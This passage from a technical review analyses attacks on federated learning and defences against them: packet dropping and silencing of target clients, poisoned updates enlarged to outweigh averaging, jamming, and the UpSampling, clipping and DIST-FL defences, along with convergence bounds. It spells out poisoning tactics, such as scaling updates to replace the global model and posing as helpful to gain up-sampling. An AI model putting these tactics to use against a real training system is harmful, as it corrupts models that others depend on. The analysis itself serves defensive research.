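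UpSampling can only increase the contribution of target clients that the attacker has not blocked, so if the attacker blocks all of them, the expected number of target updates is zero for any λ. The defence also works better when more clients hold the target class. On EMNIST with plain traffic, average target accuracy with UpSampling rose from 53% with nine target clients to 75% with 15, with two thirds of them blocked in both cases.

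The server could instead reuse the last update it received from a missing client, as some systems do for clients with slow connections. Severi expects this to work badly against dropping because a blocked client, unlike a slow one, never sends a new update, and its old one fits the model less and less well as training goes on. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues give the example of a medical model that loses the clients representing minority patients. They think client selection or partial reweighting may reduce the damage, but that fairness is hard to guarantee once many clients have dropped out.

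The server must also identify the surviving target clients. Suppose it up-samples 15 of 60 clients with λ = 2, and ten target clients survive. Each survivor takes part in a third of the rounds if the server up-samples it and a ninth if the server misses it. If the server finds a quarter of the survivors, as it would by picking 15 clients at random, the average remains at 1.67 target updates per round and the defence has no effect. Restoring the normal average of 2.5 requires finding about 63% of them. A server that sees separate updates can do this easily on these datasets, since the same scoring method found at least 14 of the 15 target clients on FashionMNIST and DBPedia within 20 rounds. If the server misses a client early on, the mistake also takes longer to correct, because that client now takes part in one round in nine instead of one in six.

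Up-sampling can give extra places to clients the attacker is already blocking, because the published algorithm has no step that removes a client for failing to reply. A client that scored well before the attack started may stay on the list, since no new updates arrive to change its average. In the DBPedia example, if the five blocked clients remain among the 15 the server favours, they take up an average of 1.67 of the ten places in each round, twice as many as under random selection. This does not affect the survivors, whose selection probability is 2/60 however long the list is. It does reduce the number of updates from clients without target data, which send an average of five per round instead of the six they would send if the server favoured only the ten survivors.

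Removing clients that repeatedly fail to reply would save those places, but it would also make the server less likely to select clients that hold exactly the data it needs, because it cannot distinguish a blocked client from one with a poor connection. If the attacker blocked these clients only some of the time, the server would receive even fewer of their updates.

### The choice of λ and the search for new clients

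Severi and colleagues used λ = 2 in every experiment. A larger value might have restored normal accuracy on EMNIST. With three of nine target clients left, λ = 3 would bring the average back to 0.9 target updates per round. If the server favoured nine clients, each of the other 91 would be about 20% less likely to be selected, compared with 10% for λ = 2. It is unclear whether accuracy would also recover, because the model would depend even more on the data of three clients. Up-sampling also changes the training objective by giving the favoured clients' errors more weight, and a larger λ strengthens this effect.

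The study says only that k_S and T_S were "varied", so it does not show how sensitive the defence is to either. In practice the server does not know k. If it sets k_S too low, it leaves out some target clients and makes them less likely to take part than before. If it sets k_S too high, it up-samples clients without the class and reaches the limit on λ sooner. With a short waiting period T_S, the server risks choosing a poor list of clients to up-sample, while a long one gives an attacker time to do damage before up-sampling starts.

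For groups with very few clients, Severi and colleagues suggest recruiting new clients that hold the group's data. In cross-device training the server usually has many more devices to draw on. If the attacker has blocked five target clients in the DBPedia pool, adding five new ones would raise the average from 1.67 to 10 × 15 / 65 = 2.3 target updates per round, even without up-sampling. Recruitment also brings in new examples, and the attacker has to identify the new clients before it can block them. However, the server has to find these clients without looking at their data. If the attacker controls the network in the region where most of the group lives, recruits from there may be as easy to block as the clients they replace, so the server would do better to recruit group members who live elsewhere.

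## UpSampling and clipping against dropping combined with poisoning

An attacker who blocks honest updates can also send corrupted ones. Severi and colleagues tested an attacker who controls several malicious clients and part of the network, and they combined UpSampling with clipping to defend against both dropping and poisoning. On one DBPedia class, this combination kept accuracy at 94% under an attack that otherwise reduced it to zero. On EMNIST, where the attack was heavier, accuracy remained far below normal with the same defenses when the attacker could read the updates.

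### Relabelled data and enlarged updates

Each malicious client has the same mix of data as a target client but labels every example of the target class as some other class. It then trains as usual, so its copy of the model learns to misclassify the target class. The client multiplies the resulting update by 10 before sending it.

The multiplication counteracts the server's averaging. An ordinary update moves the global model a fortieth of the way towards the client's own model, and multiplying the update by ten increases this to a quarter of the way. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case, in which a client multiplies its update by m/η, which would be 40 here, and can replace the global model with its own in a single round, as long as the honest updates are small.

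In the main tests, the attacker blocked some honest clients and controlled an equal number of malicious ones. That number was two thirds of k on EMNIST (6, 8 or 10) and a third of k on FashionMNIST and DBPedia (5). Without a defence, target accuracy ended at 5% or less in every case, whether traffic was plain or encrypted. On FashionMNIST, Severi and colleagues also tested attackers who could see only some of the clients, and adding poisoning lowered accuracy further than dropping alone at every level of visibility.

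### What clipping limits

Clipping puts a ceiling on the norm of each update, which is its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If g is the update and G the limit, the server replaces g with

g × min(1, G/‖g‖).

The server scales any update with a norm above G down to norm G without changing its direction, and leaves all other updates unchanged.

This gives a simple bound on what one client can do in a round. FedAvg adds η/m times the sum of the updates to the model, and no clipped update has a norm above G, so one client can move the model by at most

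(η/m) × G = ηG/m.

With η = 0.25, G = 1 and m = 10, the limit per client, ηG/m, is 0.025. Even if all ten clients in a round were malicious, they could move the model by no more than ηG, or 0.25. The limit per client assumes the server always divides by m. If it averages only the updates that arrive, and nine of the ten arrive, the limit rises to 0.028.

The clipping bound applies each time a malicious client takes part, so the total change these clients can make to the model grows with the number of rounds. If 10 of EMNIST's 100 clients are malicious, one takes part per round on average. Over 100 rounds, they could move the model by up to 2.5, unless honest updates counteract them.

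Clipping is most useful when the limit G is close to the norm of an ordinary update. Suppose G = 1 and a malicious client multiplies its poisoned update by 10. If the update's original norm was 2, the server would clip it to 1 with or without the multiplication, so the multiplication has no effect. If the original norm was 0.3, the multiplication raises it to 3, and clipping reduces it to 1, which is still more than three times the original.

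Sun and colleagues tested clipping on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. Their attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by certain people as 1s. The attacker controlled one client in every round, knew the clipping limit and trained the malicious update to stay within it. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates had norms below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. The attack also weakened when malicious clients made up less than 1% of the total. The experiments by Severi and colleagues were a much harder test for clipping because malicious clients made up 6% to 10% of the total.

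### Why dropping strengthens poisoning

Severi and colleagues measured the two attacks separately and together on EMNIST's class 0, with clipping on, plain traffic and 15 target clients.

| Attack | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 7 clients blocked | 59% |
| 7 malicious clients | 66% |
| Both | 40% |

Dropping alone caused a loss of 21 points, poisoning alone 14, and the two together 40. The combined loss is five points more than the sum of the separate losses, but that difference could be chance. Clipping also changed which attack did more damage. Without it, poisoning was more effective than dropping, even when the attacker knew the target clients in advance. In shorter runs of 50 rounds, dropping appeared more effective than poisoning, probably because a model has to see some examples of a class before it can start learning it.

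Dropping removes honest updates that would otherwise repair a poisoned model. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give a formula that describes the effect. If f of N clients are malicious and take part with probability p_B, while honest clients take part with probability p_H, the expected malicious share of the participants is

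f × p_B / (f × p_B + (N − f) × p_H).

Their paper is purely theoretical, but the formula fits these experiments well. In EMNIST with 15 target clients, assuming that the 10 malicious clients are among the 100, blocking 10 of the 90 honest clients raises the malicious share of all updates only from 10% to 11%. However, only 15 of the honest clients have examples of the target class. Together with the 10 malicious clients, which have falsely labeled examples, they make a group of 25, of which 40% are malicious. Blocking 10 of the 15 honest clients raises that share to 67%.

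With UpSampling, the server selects the malicious clients less often, because their updates raise the loss on the target class and they get low scores. In the EMNIST example, the surviving target clients send an average of 1.0 updates per round instead of 0.5, and the malicious clients send 0.82 instead of 1.0. The malicious share of these updates falls from 67% to 45%.

### Each defence alone and both together

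The next table shows final accuracy on class 1 under the combined attack, with 15 target clients.

| Dataset and traffic | No attack | No defence | Clipping | UpSampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, plain | 87% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 94% |
| DBPedia, encrypted | 87% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| EMNIST, plain | 96% | 0% | 18% | 4% | 51% |
| EMNIST, encrypted | 96% | 0% | 48% | 6% | 94% |

Clipping alone fails because it cannot restore missing updates. On DBPedia with plain traffic, dropping alone had reduced accuracy on this class to 17%, and the clipped poisoned updates removed the rest. Clipping did better where the model could still learn the class from the remaining clients. On FashionMNIST, average accuracy over the three classes was 59% with clipping alone under both attacks, compared with 70% under dropping without poisoning.

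UpSampling alone fails because the enlarged poisoned updates outweigh the extra honest ones. On DBPedia with UpSampling, the ten surviving target clients send an average of 3.33 updates per round, and the five malicious clients send 0.56. If a poisoned update is about as large as an honest one before the client enlarges it tenfold, those 0.56 updates have the same effect as 5.6 ordinary ones. Clipping removes most of that advantage, and the honest updates then outweigh the poisoned ones by about six to one.

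Without clipping, the model may also become unstable. In one EMNIST case with UpSampling alone, accuracy on the full test set ended at 68%, compared with 86% to 88% in the other eight cases. The 68% is an average of four runs, so it could reflect three normal runs and one in which accuracy fell to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

Poisoning can lower accuracy a good deal even when both defences work. On DBPedia's class 9 with plain traffic, UpSampling alone kept accuracy at 91% when the attacker only blocked clients. When the attacker also poisoned, UpSampling and clipping together kept it at 62%, just above the normal 60%.

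### Where both defences fall short

With plain traffic, the combined defence failed to restore normal accuracy in all nine EMNIST cases.

| Target clients | Class 0: no attack | Class 0: both defences | Class 1: no attack | Class 1: both defences | Class 9: no attack | Class 9: both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 66% | 31% | 92% | 30% | 56% | 23% |
| 12 | 78% | 40% | 95% | 60% | 67% | 29% |
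| 15 | 80% | 35% | 96% | 51% | 75% | 40% |

The shortfall ranges from 33 points for class 9 to 62 points for class 1, both with nine target clients. A model that recognises 23% of 9s is of little practical use for that digit, even though clipping alone achieved only 1%.

Having more target clients did not reliably help. Average accuracy rose from 28% with nine target clients to 43% with 12, but was 42% with 15, whereas against dropping alone it kept rising. This may be because the attacker's resources grew with the target population, from six malicious clients to ten.

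With nine target clients, accuracy on class 1 rose from 4% halfway through training to 30% at the end, so more rounds might raise it further. With 15 target clients, it changed little over the same period, from 53% to 51%.

The malicious share of updates from clients with target-class examples largely explains where the defence works. The shares below are calculated from the selection probabilities, assuming the server finds all the surviving target clients. The accuracies are averages over the three classes, with plain traffic.

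| Dataset and target clients | Malicious share under dropping | Malicious share with UpSampling | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, 9 | 67% | 47% | 71% | 28% |
| EMNIST, 12 | 67% | 46% | 80% | 43% |
| EMNIST, 15 | 67% | 45% | 84% | 42% |
| FashionMNIST, 15 | 33% | 14% | 76% | 80% |
| DBPedia, 15 | 33% | 14% | 67% | 78% |

On EMNIST, nearly half of these updates are still malicious after up-sampling, so the clipped malicious updates and the honest ones roughly cancel out. On the other two datasets, the honest updates dominate. However, the attacker blocked and controlled two thirds of k on EMNIST and only one third on the others, so the comparison does not show that EMNIST is harder to defend. The tables include no run with both defences that tests EMNIST under the lighter attack or the other datasets under the heavier one.

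Encrypted traffic provides a partial check. With encryption, the attacker on EMNIST often blocks the wrong clients, so more target clients remain. The same calculation gives a malicious share of about 30%. With both defences, average accuracy was 71%, 79% and 79% for 9, 12 and 15 target clients, all within five points of normal.

The EMNIST failures with unencrypted traffic also matter for encrypted systems, because an attacker may still be able to identify the target clients by watching which clients the server selects more often.

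### Choosing the limit

Severi and colleagues used a clipping limit of 1 throughout. A lower limit would restrict malicious clients further, but it would also shrink honest updates and slow down learning. A related experiment in Nita-Rotaru's 2023 talk shows how hard it can be to choose a limit. Sixty clients, a tenth of them malicious, exchanged updates directly without a server. With a limit of 0.05, the model did not converge. A limit of 0.25 cut the success rate of a backdoor attack from 100% to 40% but greatly reduced accuracy, and with limits of 0.5 and 1 the success rate was close to 100%. These numbers do not transfer directly to a system with a server, since the size of an update depends on the model and on how long each client trains.

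Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) found in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* that a fixed clipping limit can also work against one attack and fail against another. They trained a digit classifier with three malicious clients and ten honest ones, whose data differed sharply. The server combined updates with a method designed to tolerate attackers. Adding a fixed limit of 2 worked well against clients that reversed the direction of the honest update, but failed completely against clients that trained on false labels. This result is relevant here because the malicious clients in the combined attack also use false labels, although they change the labels of only one class and enlarge their updates.

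Allouah and colleagues also prove that no fixed limit preserves the standard guarantee for such methods. The guarantee requires the server's result to be close to the honest average whenever honest updates are close to one another. For example, if every honest client sends the same update with a norm of 5, the result should be exactly that update, but a limit of 1 makes this impossible, however few attackers there are.

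Their alternative sets a new limit in each round. To tolerate f malicious clients among n participants, the server clips the largest 2(f/n)(n − f) updates, rounded down, to the norm of the next largest one. With n = 10 and f = 3, it would clip the four largest updates to the norm of the fifth. This avoids guessing a limit in advance but requires a guess for f. It might also shrink useful updates from a small group if those updates tend to be among the largest. The 2022 experiments did not combine UpSampling with an adaptive limit.

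Random selection can also make malicious clients a majority in some rounds, even if they are a small minority overall, and a single such round can ruin training. In *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) address this by clipping the change in each client's gradient since the last step. They set the limit in proportion to how far the model has just moved, so it tightens as training settles. They prove that the method converges even if most rounds involve only one client, who may be malicious.

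For EMNIST with 10 malicious clients among 100, malicious clients would be a majority of the ten clients selected in only about three rounds per 100,000. Once the attacker starts blocking, however, they are often a majority of the clients that hold target-class examples. The guarantees of Malinovsky and colleagues and of Allouah and colleagues concern the average loss over all honest clients, so they allow a model that does badly on one small class.

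### Cooperating attackers in small systems

*Power to the Clients* (Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025) studies a different kind of poisoner, called a dictator client, which tries to make the final model reflect only its own data. After each round, the dictator calculates how far the other clients have moved the model and subtracts that movement from its next update. In the main experiments, five clients each held two of the ten classes in an image dataset, and all five took part in every round. One dictator reduced accuracy on every other client's classes to zero.

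Clipping stopped a single dictator, because cancelling the work of four clients takes a large update. It was much less effective against dictators that cooperated and split this task between them. With three dictators on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy on the two honest clients' classes was 0% and 1.6% even with clipping.

Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri explain that the defence weakens as the dictators form a majority, because their combined updates outweigh the honest ones even after clipping. Their results suggest that a majority is not always necessary. With two dictators out of five clients on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, clipping left accuracy on the three honest clients' classes at 0.4%, 10.6% and 0%, compared with 96%, 88% and 66% in ordinary training. Two dictators did less damage on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 13%, 0.9% and 25%, compared with 39%, 24% and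 53%. One possible reason is that only one honest client held each class, so the two dictators outnumbered the clients that could train the model on it.

UpSampling could not help in this system, because every client already takes part in every round. The experiment also used one gradient step per client instead of several passes over the data, so clipping may fail at a different point under FedAvg.

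### Attacks the 2022 tests leave out

The malicious clients in the 2022 tests always multiplied their updates by 10 and relied on whatever remained after clipping. Sun and colleagues suggest that an attacker who knows the clipping limit could design the most harmful update within it, and could plan over several rounds. In the tests with UpSampling, Severi and colleagues kept the number of malicious clients equal to the number of blocked clients. An attacker with fixed resources might do more damage with a different split between the two.

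The most important omission is a test of malicious clients that try to be up-sampled. The tested clients worked against the target class whenever the server selected them, so they scored low and stayed off the server's list. A more careful attacker could have its clients send helpful updates until the server up-samples them. Suppose all five malicious clients in the DBPedia experiment joined the ten surviving target clients on the list. Together they would take part 1.67 times per round on average instead of 0.56. Clipping would still limit each update to 0.025, but once they began poisoning, a third of the updates from clients with target-class examples would be malicious, the same share as without UpSampling.

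## Silence attacks and the error no server can remove

UpSampling can help a group only if some of its clients' updates reach the server. In *Federated Learning in the Presence of Adversarial Client Unavailability*, Su, Xu and Yang (2023) proved that an attacker who silences clients can always force some error, whatever method the server uses, and that this error grows with the share of clients silenced. They also showed that simple variants of two standard methods come within a constant factor of the best possible result. The journal version, *Federated Learning Under Adversarial Silence Attacks*, added Ming Xiang as an author.

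### How the attacker chooses its victims

In each round the server picks m of the n clients at random, and each chosen client draws a fresh batch of its own data. The attacker then decides which of them to silence. It knows every client's data, including the batches just drawn, and which clients took part in earlier rounds. It can choose new victims in every round but cannot alter an update. The attackers in the 2022 packet-dropping experiments knew far less, because they had to infer which clients mattered.

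The silenced fraction ε limits this power. If all clients hold equal amounts of data, the attacker can silence at most εm of the m selected clients. Otherwise, ε limits how much data the silenced clients can hold.

The updates that arrive are all honest, but they no longer represent the whole population, a problem called selection bias. Suppose each client holds one number drawn from a bell curve, and the server wants the average. Silencing the 10% of clients with the highest numbers lowers the average of the rest by about 0.2 standard deviations. Random failures would raise the average in some rounds and lower it in others, but an attacker can shift it in the same direction every round.

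### Two groups, one of them silent

Suppose 90 clients each hold the number 0 and the other ten each hold an unknown number a. The server has to estimate the average of all 100, which is a/10, but the attacker always silences the ten. The correct answer is 0 if a is 0 and 1 if a is 10. The server receives only zeros in both cases, however long training runs, so any rule for combining them gives the same result, which is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases.

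If a could be a million, the error could be enormous. Any guarantee therefore needs a limit on how much clients differ. Su and colleagues write the overall objective F as a weighted average of the clients' own losses F_i, with weights w_i, and assume that for every model θ

Σ w_i ‖∇F_i(θ)‖² ≤ B² ‖∇F(θ)‖² + G².

The gradient ∇F_i shows how client i would change the model to reduce its loss. G measures how strongly the clients' gradients differ even when they cancel out overall. B, which is at least 1, allows larger differences where the overall gradient is larger. With IID data, B = 1 and G = 0. A third quantity, σ², measures gradient noise, the average variance from computing gradients on small batches.

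In the example with a = 10, suppose each client's loss is half the squared distance between the model's number and the client's own. Then B = 1, and G² is the variance of the 100 numbers, which is 9.

### The upper and lower bounds

The server's update rule in the FedAvg variant is

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + β Σ w_i (θ_i − θ_t),

where the sum covers only the clients that replied, θ_i is the model client i sends back, and β makes up for the clients that did not take part. A missing update counts as no change. With equal clients and β = n/m, each update has a weight of 1/m however many arrive. If the attacker silences eight of ten clients, the other two have a weight of a tenth each, whereas averaging only the received updates would give them a half each. The second variant adapts FedProx, in which each client also pays a penalty for moving far from the global model. Neither variant needs to know ε.

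For non-convex losses, the usual case with neural networks, the revised preprint gives this bound for the FedAvg variant:

E‖∇F(θ_R)‖² ≤ 3(F(θ_0) − F_min) / (βps Σ η_t) + (4ε + cβsL Σ η_t² / Σ η_t)(G + σ)².

Here θ_R is the model from a randomly chosen round, F_min is the lowest possible loss, p = m/n, s is the number of local training steps, η_t is the clients' learning rate, L limits how quickly gradients can change, and c is a constant. The FedProx variant has the same bound with s = 1. If the learning rate falls at a suitable pace, every term except one shrinks towards zero, leaving at most

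4ε(G + σ)².

If F is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least µ everywhere, the expected squared distance from the best model ends at no more than 4ε(G + σ)²/µ².

The lower bound applies to any algorithm, however long it trains. There is always some set of clients and some pattern of silence for which

E‖∇F(θ)‖² ≥ ε(G² + σ²) / (8(1 − ε)),

and for which the expected squared distance from the best model is at least this amount divided by µ². In the two-group example the formula gives 0.1 × 9 / 7.2 = 0.125, and the error the attacker can actually force is 0.5² = 0.25.

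The remaining error therefore scales with the silenced fraction times the sum of squared heterogeneity and squared noise, although the upper and lower bounds match only up to a constant. Since (G + σ)² lies between G² + σ² and twice that amount, the upper bound is 32(1 − ε) to 64(1 − ε) times the lower one.

The proof that gives the upper bound its factor of 4 also assumes that √ε × B is below 0.1. Because B is at least 1, this covers only attackers who silence less than 1% of the selected data. The first version of the preprint allowed √ε × B to reach 0.8, or ε up to 64% when B = 1, but did not specify the constant. For strongly convex losses, the limit on √ε × B is stricter because it is multiplied by µ/L.

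Most of the proof consists of limiting the selection bias. The squared size of the missing part of an update is at most the total weight of the silenced clients times the weighted sum of the selected clients' squared gradients. The first factor is at most pε, and the second is on average at most p(B²‖∇F‖² + G² + σ²). Taking the square root gives a bias of at most

p√ε (B‖∇F‖ + G + σ).

The bias can thus grow with the square root of ε, so silencing 1% of the data can shift the update by up to a tenth of the typical gradient size. The theorem is stated in terms of squared error, so ε appears there without the root.

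The noise term depends on the attacker seeing each batch before choosing which clients to silence. Even when all clients have the same data distribution, the attacker can silence those whose batches happen to pull the model in a useful direction. If it had to choose without seeing the batches, this noise would average out over many rounds. Encryption that hides the updates would therefore remove much of the attacker's advantage, but it would not help a group whose clients are always silenced.

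### The experiments with silenced clients

Su and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten selected per round, and strongly non-IID data. The attacker first ran two trial versions of the training to list the clients whose gradients changed most between an early and a later round, then silenced clients from this list in the real run. With ε = 0.8, only two clients took part per round. Both variants had higher overall test accuracy than ordinary FedAvg, FedProx and MIFA, which reuses missing clients' last updates. Methods designed to resist false updates, such as clipping and the geometric median, did clearly worse than both variants. With ε = 0.2, most methods performed about equally well.

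These experiments support the fixed-weight update rule more than they test the theorem, because an ε of 0.8 fails both versions of the theorem's condition. The attack's description is also hard to reconcile with its results. The stated settings put 35 of the 100 clients on the attacker's list, so a random draw of ten would include 3.5 of them on average, too few for the attacker to silence eight in every round.

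### What resampling can and cannot restore

The lower bound also applies to UpSampling, because the bound holds even if the server can use every client the attacker has not silenced. Sampling those clients in different proportions cannot reveal the silenced clients' data.

Resampling can restore the weight of clients whose updates sometimes get through. If random failures block four fifths of a group's updates, selecting its clients five times as often restores the usual average number of updates, provided the pool is large enough. But an attacker who reads the updates could let through only the least useful fifth. The group would then regain its normal weight in the average, but the server would still learn from a skewed sample of the group's data.

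Other methods for unreliable clients also depend on receiving updates from them. In *FedAR* (2024), the server uses each client's latest update in place of a missing one and gives it slightly more weight the longer the client has been inactive. Storing these updates takes memory proportional to the number of clients times the size of the model, which *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) seeks to avoid. The FedAWE method in *Efficient Federated Learning against Heterogeneous and Non-stationary Client Unavailability* (2024) compensates for missed work with a small, fixed amount of extra memory. In the two-group example, none of these methods would have any updates from the ten silent clients to reuse or scale up.

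### Small overall error can hide a large group error

The theorem measures error in the overall objective, which can be small even when target accuracy is very low. Suppose the model consists of two numbers, x and y, where x matters only to the 90 clients and y only to the ten. The correct value of y is 10, but if the attacker silences the ten clients from the start, y stays at its initial value of 0. The squared gradient for these clients is then 10² = 100. Their gradient has a weight of one tenth in the overall objective, so it adds only 1² = 1 to the theorem's error measure.

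The upper bound also does not apply to this case. The heterogeneity condition holds for every y only if B² is at least 10, so with ε = 0.1, √ε × B is at least 1. Su and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large once ε × B² exceeds 1, if the losses need not be strongly convex. They conclude that systems with more varied clients need better protection against dropping. A classifier's weights for a rare class behave partly like y, but training on other classes can also push them in the wrong direction. An operator therefore cannot use the theorem to promise a minimum target accuracy.

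### Jamming clients in a wireless network

The theory covers the worst possible choice of victims, but a real attacker has to choose victims based on what it can observe. *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2022) simulated ten radio sensors learning to distinguish two kinds of signal. All ten took part in every round, and accuracy without an attack was 94.4%. The attacker could jam the uplink, which carries a client's update to the server, or the downlink, which carries the new global model to a client.

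Jamming the uplink did the most damage when the victim was the client whose own model was least accurate (64.3%), reducing global accuracy to 84.8%. Shi and Sagduyu suggest that such a client probably has data the others lack. Jamming the downlink did the most damage when the victim was the client with the most accurate model (95.1%), reducing global accuracy to 63.1%.

Only uplink jamming is a silence attack. A client with a jammed downlink keeps training its own old model and sending the results to the server, which includes them in the average. The model it sends becomes more outdated each round, so downlink jamming is more like poisoning. Giving this client more weight could increase the damage.

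In the practical version of the attack, the jammer listens for three rounds and compares each client's model with the global model. It treats a large difference as a sign of low accuracy, so it jams the uplinks of the clients that differ most and the downlinks of those that differ least. The next table compares final global accuracy when the jammer kept the same victims and when it changed them between rounds.

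| Average number of victims per round | Choice of victims | Uplink jammed | Downlink jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same client | 91.4% | 63.1% |
| 1 | up to 2, changing | 90.3% | 93.5% |
| 2 | same clients | 87.3% | 60.5% |
| 2 | up to 3, changing | 94.0% | 91.4% |
| 2 | up to 4, changing | 93.6% | 93.9% |

Keeping the same victims was better for the attacker in all but one comparison, because a client that gets through occasionally can repair some of the damage. This is consistent with the theory, in which changing victims helps an attacker who sees each batch first, because the jammer could not see the batches first. Ranking the clients again in every round weakened its attack, since the later observations came from training it had already disrupted. Jamming one client's downlink raised accuracy to 96.2%, so small differences in these results may be due to chance.

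### Dropping clients with high Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the members of a group. If clients join training one at a time, a client's Shapley value is how much accuracy rises when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining.

Suppose clients A and B each hold the same nine of ten equally common classes, client C alone holds the tenth, and the model learns every class it sees perfectly. Whichever of A and B joins first adds 90 points of accuracy and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 45. C always adds 10 points, so its value is 10. An attacker who drops the client with the highest value would drop A or B and do no damage, while dropping C would stop the model from learning the tenth class. If the attacker calculated the values from accuracy on the tenth class instead, C would have a value of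 100 and the others zero.

This may help explain why the Shapley-based attack by Qian and colleagues did so little damage in the earlier experiment. They also tested two simpler attacks, in which compromised clients either never send updates or skip them at random to avoid notice. These attacks require only control of the clients' upload channel, while the Shapley attack also requires reading their updates. On MNIST, random and Shapley-based dropping both increased the number of rounds needed to reach 90% accuracy. Such attacks can therefore make training take more time and communication, even if the model eventually recovers.

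### A server that excludes clients itself

A dishonest server operator can silence clients without interfering with the network, as in the truck demonstration by Wu and colleagues. They give the number of truck clients as 30 in one place and imply 25 in another, so the 25 clients the operator excluded may have been all of them.

In a separate test, the attacker knew how the data were distributed and excluded the clients holding one class. After 30 rounds, accuracy on that class was 12.5% on CIFAR-10, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and 15.2% on a second image dataset. For comparison, when the attacker cut the number of participants from 50 to 20 at random, with data spread randomly across clients, overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 72%.

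UpSampling offers no protection here because the attacker controls the server that would run it. DIST-FL, a system by Wu and colleagues, uses 2f + 1 servers, up to f of which may be malicious. The leading server publishes a list of the updates it has received, and the others send it any that are missing. The leader can combine the updates only after f + 1 servers have confirmed, so at least one honest server has checked the list. A shared record that no server can rewrite prevents the leader from rerunning a round until it gets the clients it wants. DIST-FL's accuracy on the excluded class was 84.0% on CIFAR-10 and 81.6% on the second dataset. Training took about 2,350 seconds, compared with 1,210 on a single protected server.

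DIST-FL works because an update that one server hides can still arrive through another. Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker does not dominate the network and that honest clients can deliver their messages within a limited time. If an attacker cuts a client off from every server, DIST-FL cannot recover that client's update.

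## Power-of-Choice, Oort and VARS-FL: how biased sampling affects convergence

Selecting some clients more often than others changes which model the training converges to. UpSampling uses this effect to protect a group of clients, but the model may perform worse for clients outside the group. Power-of-Choice, Oort and VARS-FL also select clients unevenly, but they do so to train faster. Research on these methods helps to show how much harm uneven selection does and when the harm is small.

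### How up-sampling moves the end point

Suppose the model is a single number x, and each client's loss is the squared distance between x and a value of its own. That value is 1 for 15 target clients and 0 for the other 45. If the target clients receive a share q of the selections, training minimises

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x²,

which is lowest at x = q. Under uniform selection q is 15/60, so FedAvg converges to 0.25. UpSampling with λ = 2 gives the target clients half of the selections, so training converges to 0.5.

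| λ | End point | Loss of each target client | Loss of each other client | Average over all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 |
| 4 (maximum) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

With λ = 2, the target clients' loss falls by more than half, while the other clients' loss quadruples. The average loss ends (λ − 1)²/16 above its minimum, and longer training does not reduce this excess. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* gives a similar example with two clients whose best values are 0 and 100. The correct compromise is 50, but FedAvg ends far from it under most combinations of participation rates.

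If an attacker blocks five of the 15 target clients, training with uniform selection ends at 10/55, or about 0.18. With UpSampling and λ = 2, it ends at 0.4 if the five blocked clients stay on the server's list. This is above the original 0.25, just as accuracy on DBPedia ended above its normal level.

A server could remove the bias by dividing each update by the probability of selecting its client. Morishita (2026) proves in *Who Trains Matters* that this kind of weighting makes the expected update match the average over the whole population. In the example, updates from target clients would count half as much as usual and updates from other clients one and a half times as much, which would return the end point to 0.25.

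The same correction also removes the protection that up-sampling provides. With five target clients blocked, the remaining ones would have twice the usual chance of selection but half the usual weight, so training would again end at 0.18. Rounds without a target update would still be rarer, which might reduce forgetting, but the group would have no more influence on the final model than without up-sampling.

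Dividing each update's weight by its probability of arriving would work better. If the server knew that a third of the target clients' updates were missing, it could increase the weight of the rest by half and return to 0.25. Morishita also describes a version that needs only population totals, such as the share of users in each region or language, and weights the available clients to match them. Both versions assume that the available clients' data resemble the missing clients' data. Morishita tested them on synthetic data, without an attacker.

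The example exaggerates the conflict between groups because a single number cannot be both 0 and 1, whereas a neural network can learn to recognise both T-shirts and boots. Extra training on one need not harm the other, which may be why UpSampling raised accuracy on DBPedia's target class without lowering average accuracy on the other classes.

### The convergence bound for Power-of-Choice

Cho, Wang and Joshi (2020), in *Client Selection in Federated Learning*, proved a bound that includes a measure of this conflict. They also proposed Power-of-Choice, which prefers clients whose data the current model fits badly. In each round:

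1. The server draws d candidates from the n clients, with probabilities proportional to how much data each client holds.
2. It sends them the current global model, and each candidate reports its average loss on its own data.
3. The server keeps the m candidates with the highest losses, and these clients train as in FedAvg.

If d = m, this is ordinary random selection. A larger d gives a stronger preference for clients with high losses.

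In the example with 60 clients and m = 10, the d candidates include d/4 target clients on average. While x is below 0.5, these clients have the higher loss, so the server keeps them. Training therefore ends at x = 0.25 with ten candidates, about 0.375 with 15, and about 0.5 with 20 or more. x doesn't rise further because above 0.5 the other clients have the higher loss. UpSampling has no such limit, and with λ = 3 x would continue to 0.75.

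The bound uses two quantities. The first, Γ, measures how much the clients' best models conflict:

Γ = F* − Σ p_i F_i*

Here F* is the lowest possible overall loss, F_i* is the lowest possible loss for client i alone, and p_i is the client's share of the data. If one model is best for every client, Γ is zero. In the example it is 0.1875.

The other quantity is the selection skew, which compares the selected clients' excess loss with the average over all clients:

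ρ(θ, θ′) = E[(1/m) Σ (F_i(θ′) − F_i*)] / (F(θ′) − Σ p_i F_i*)

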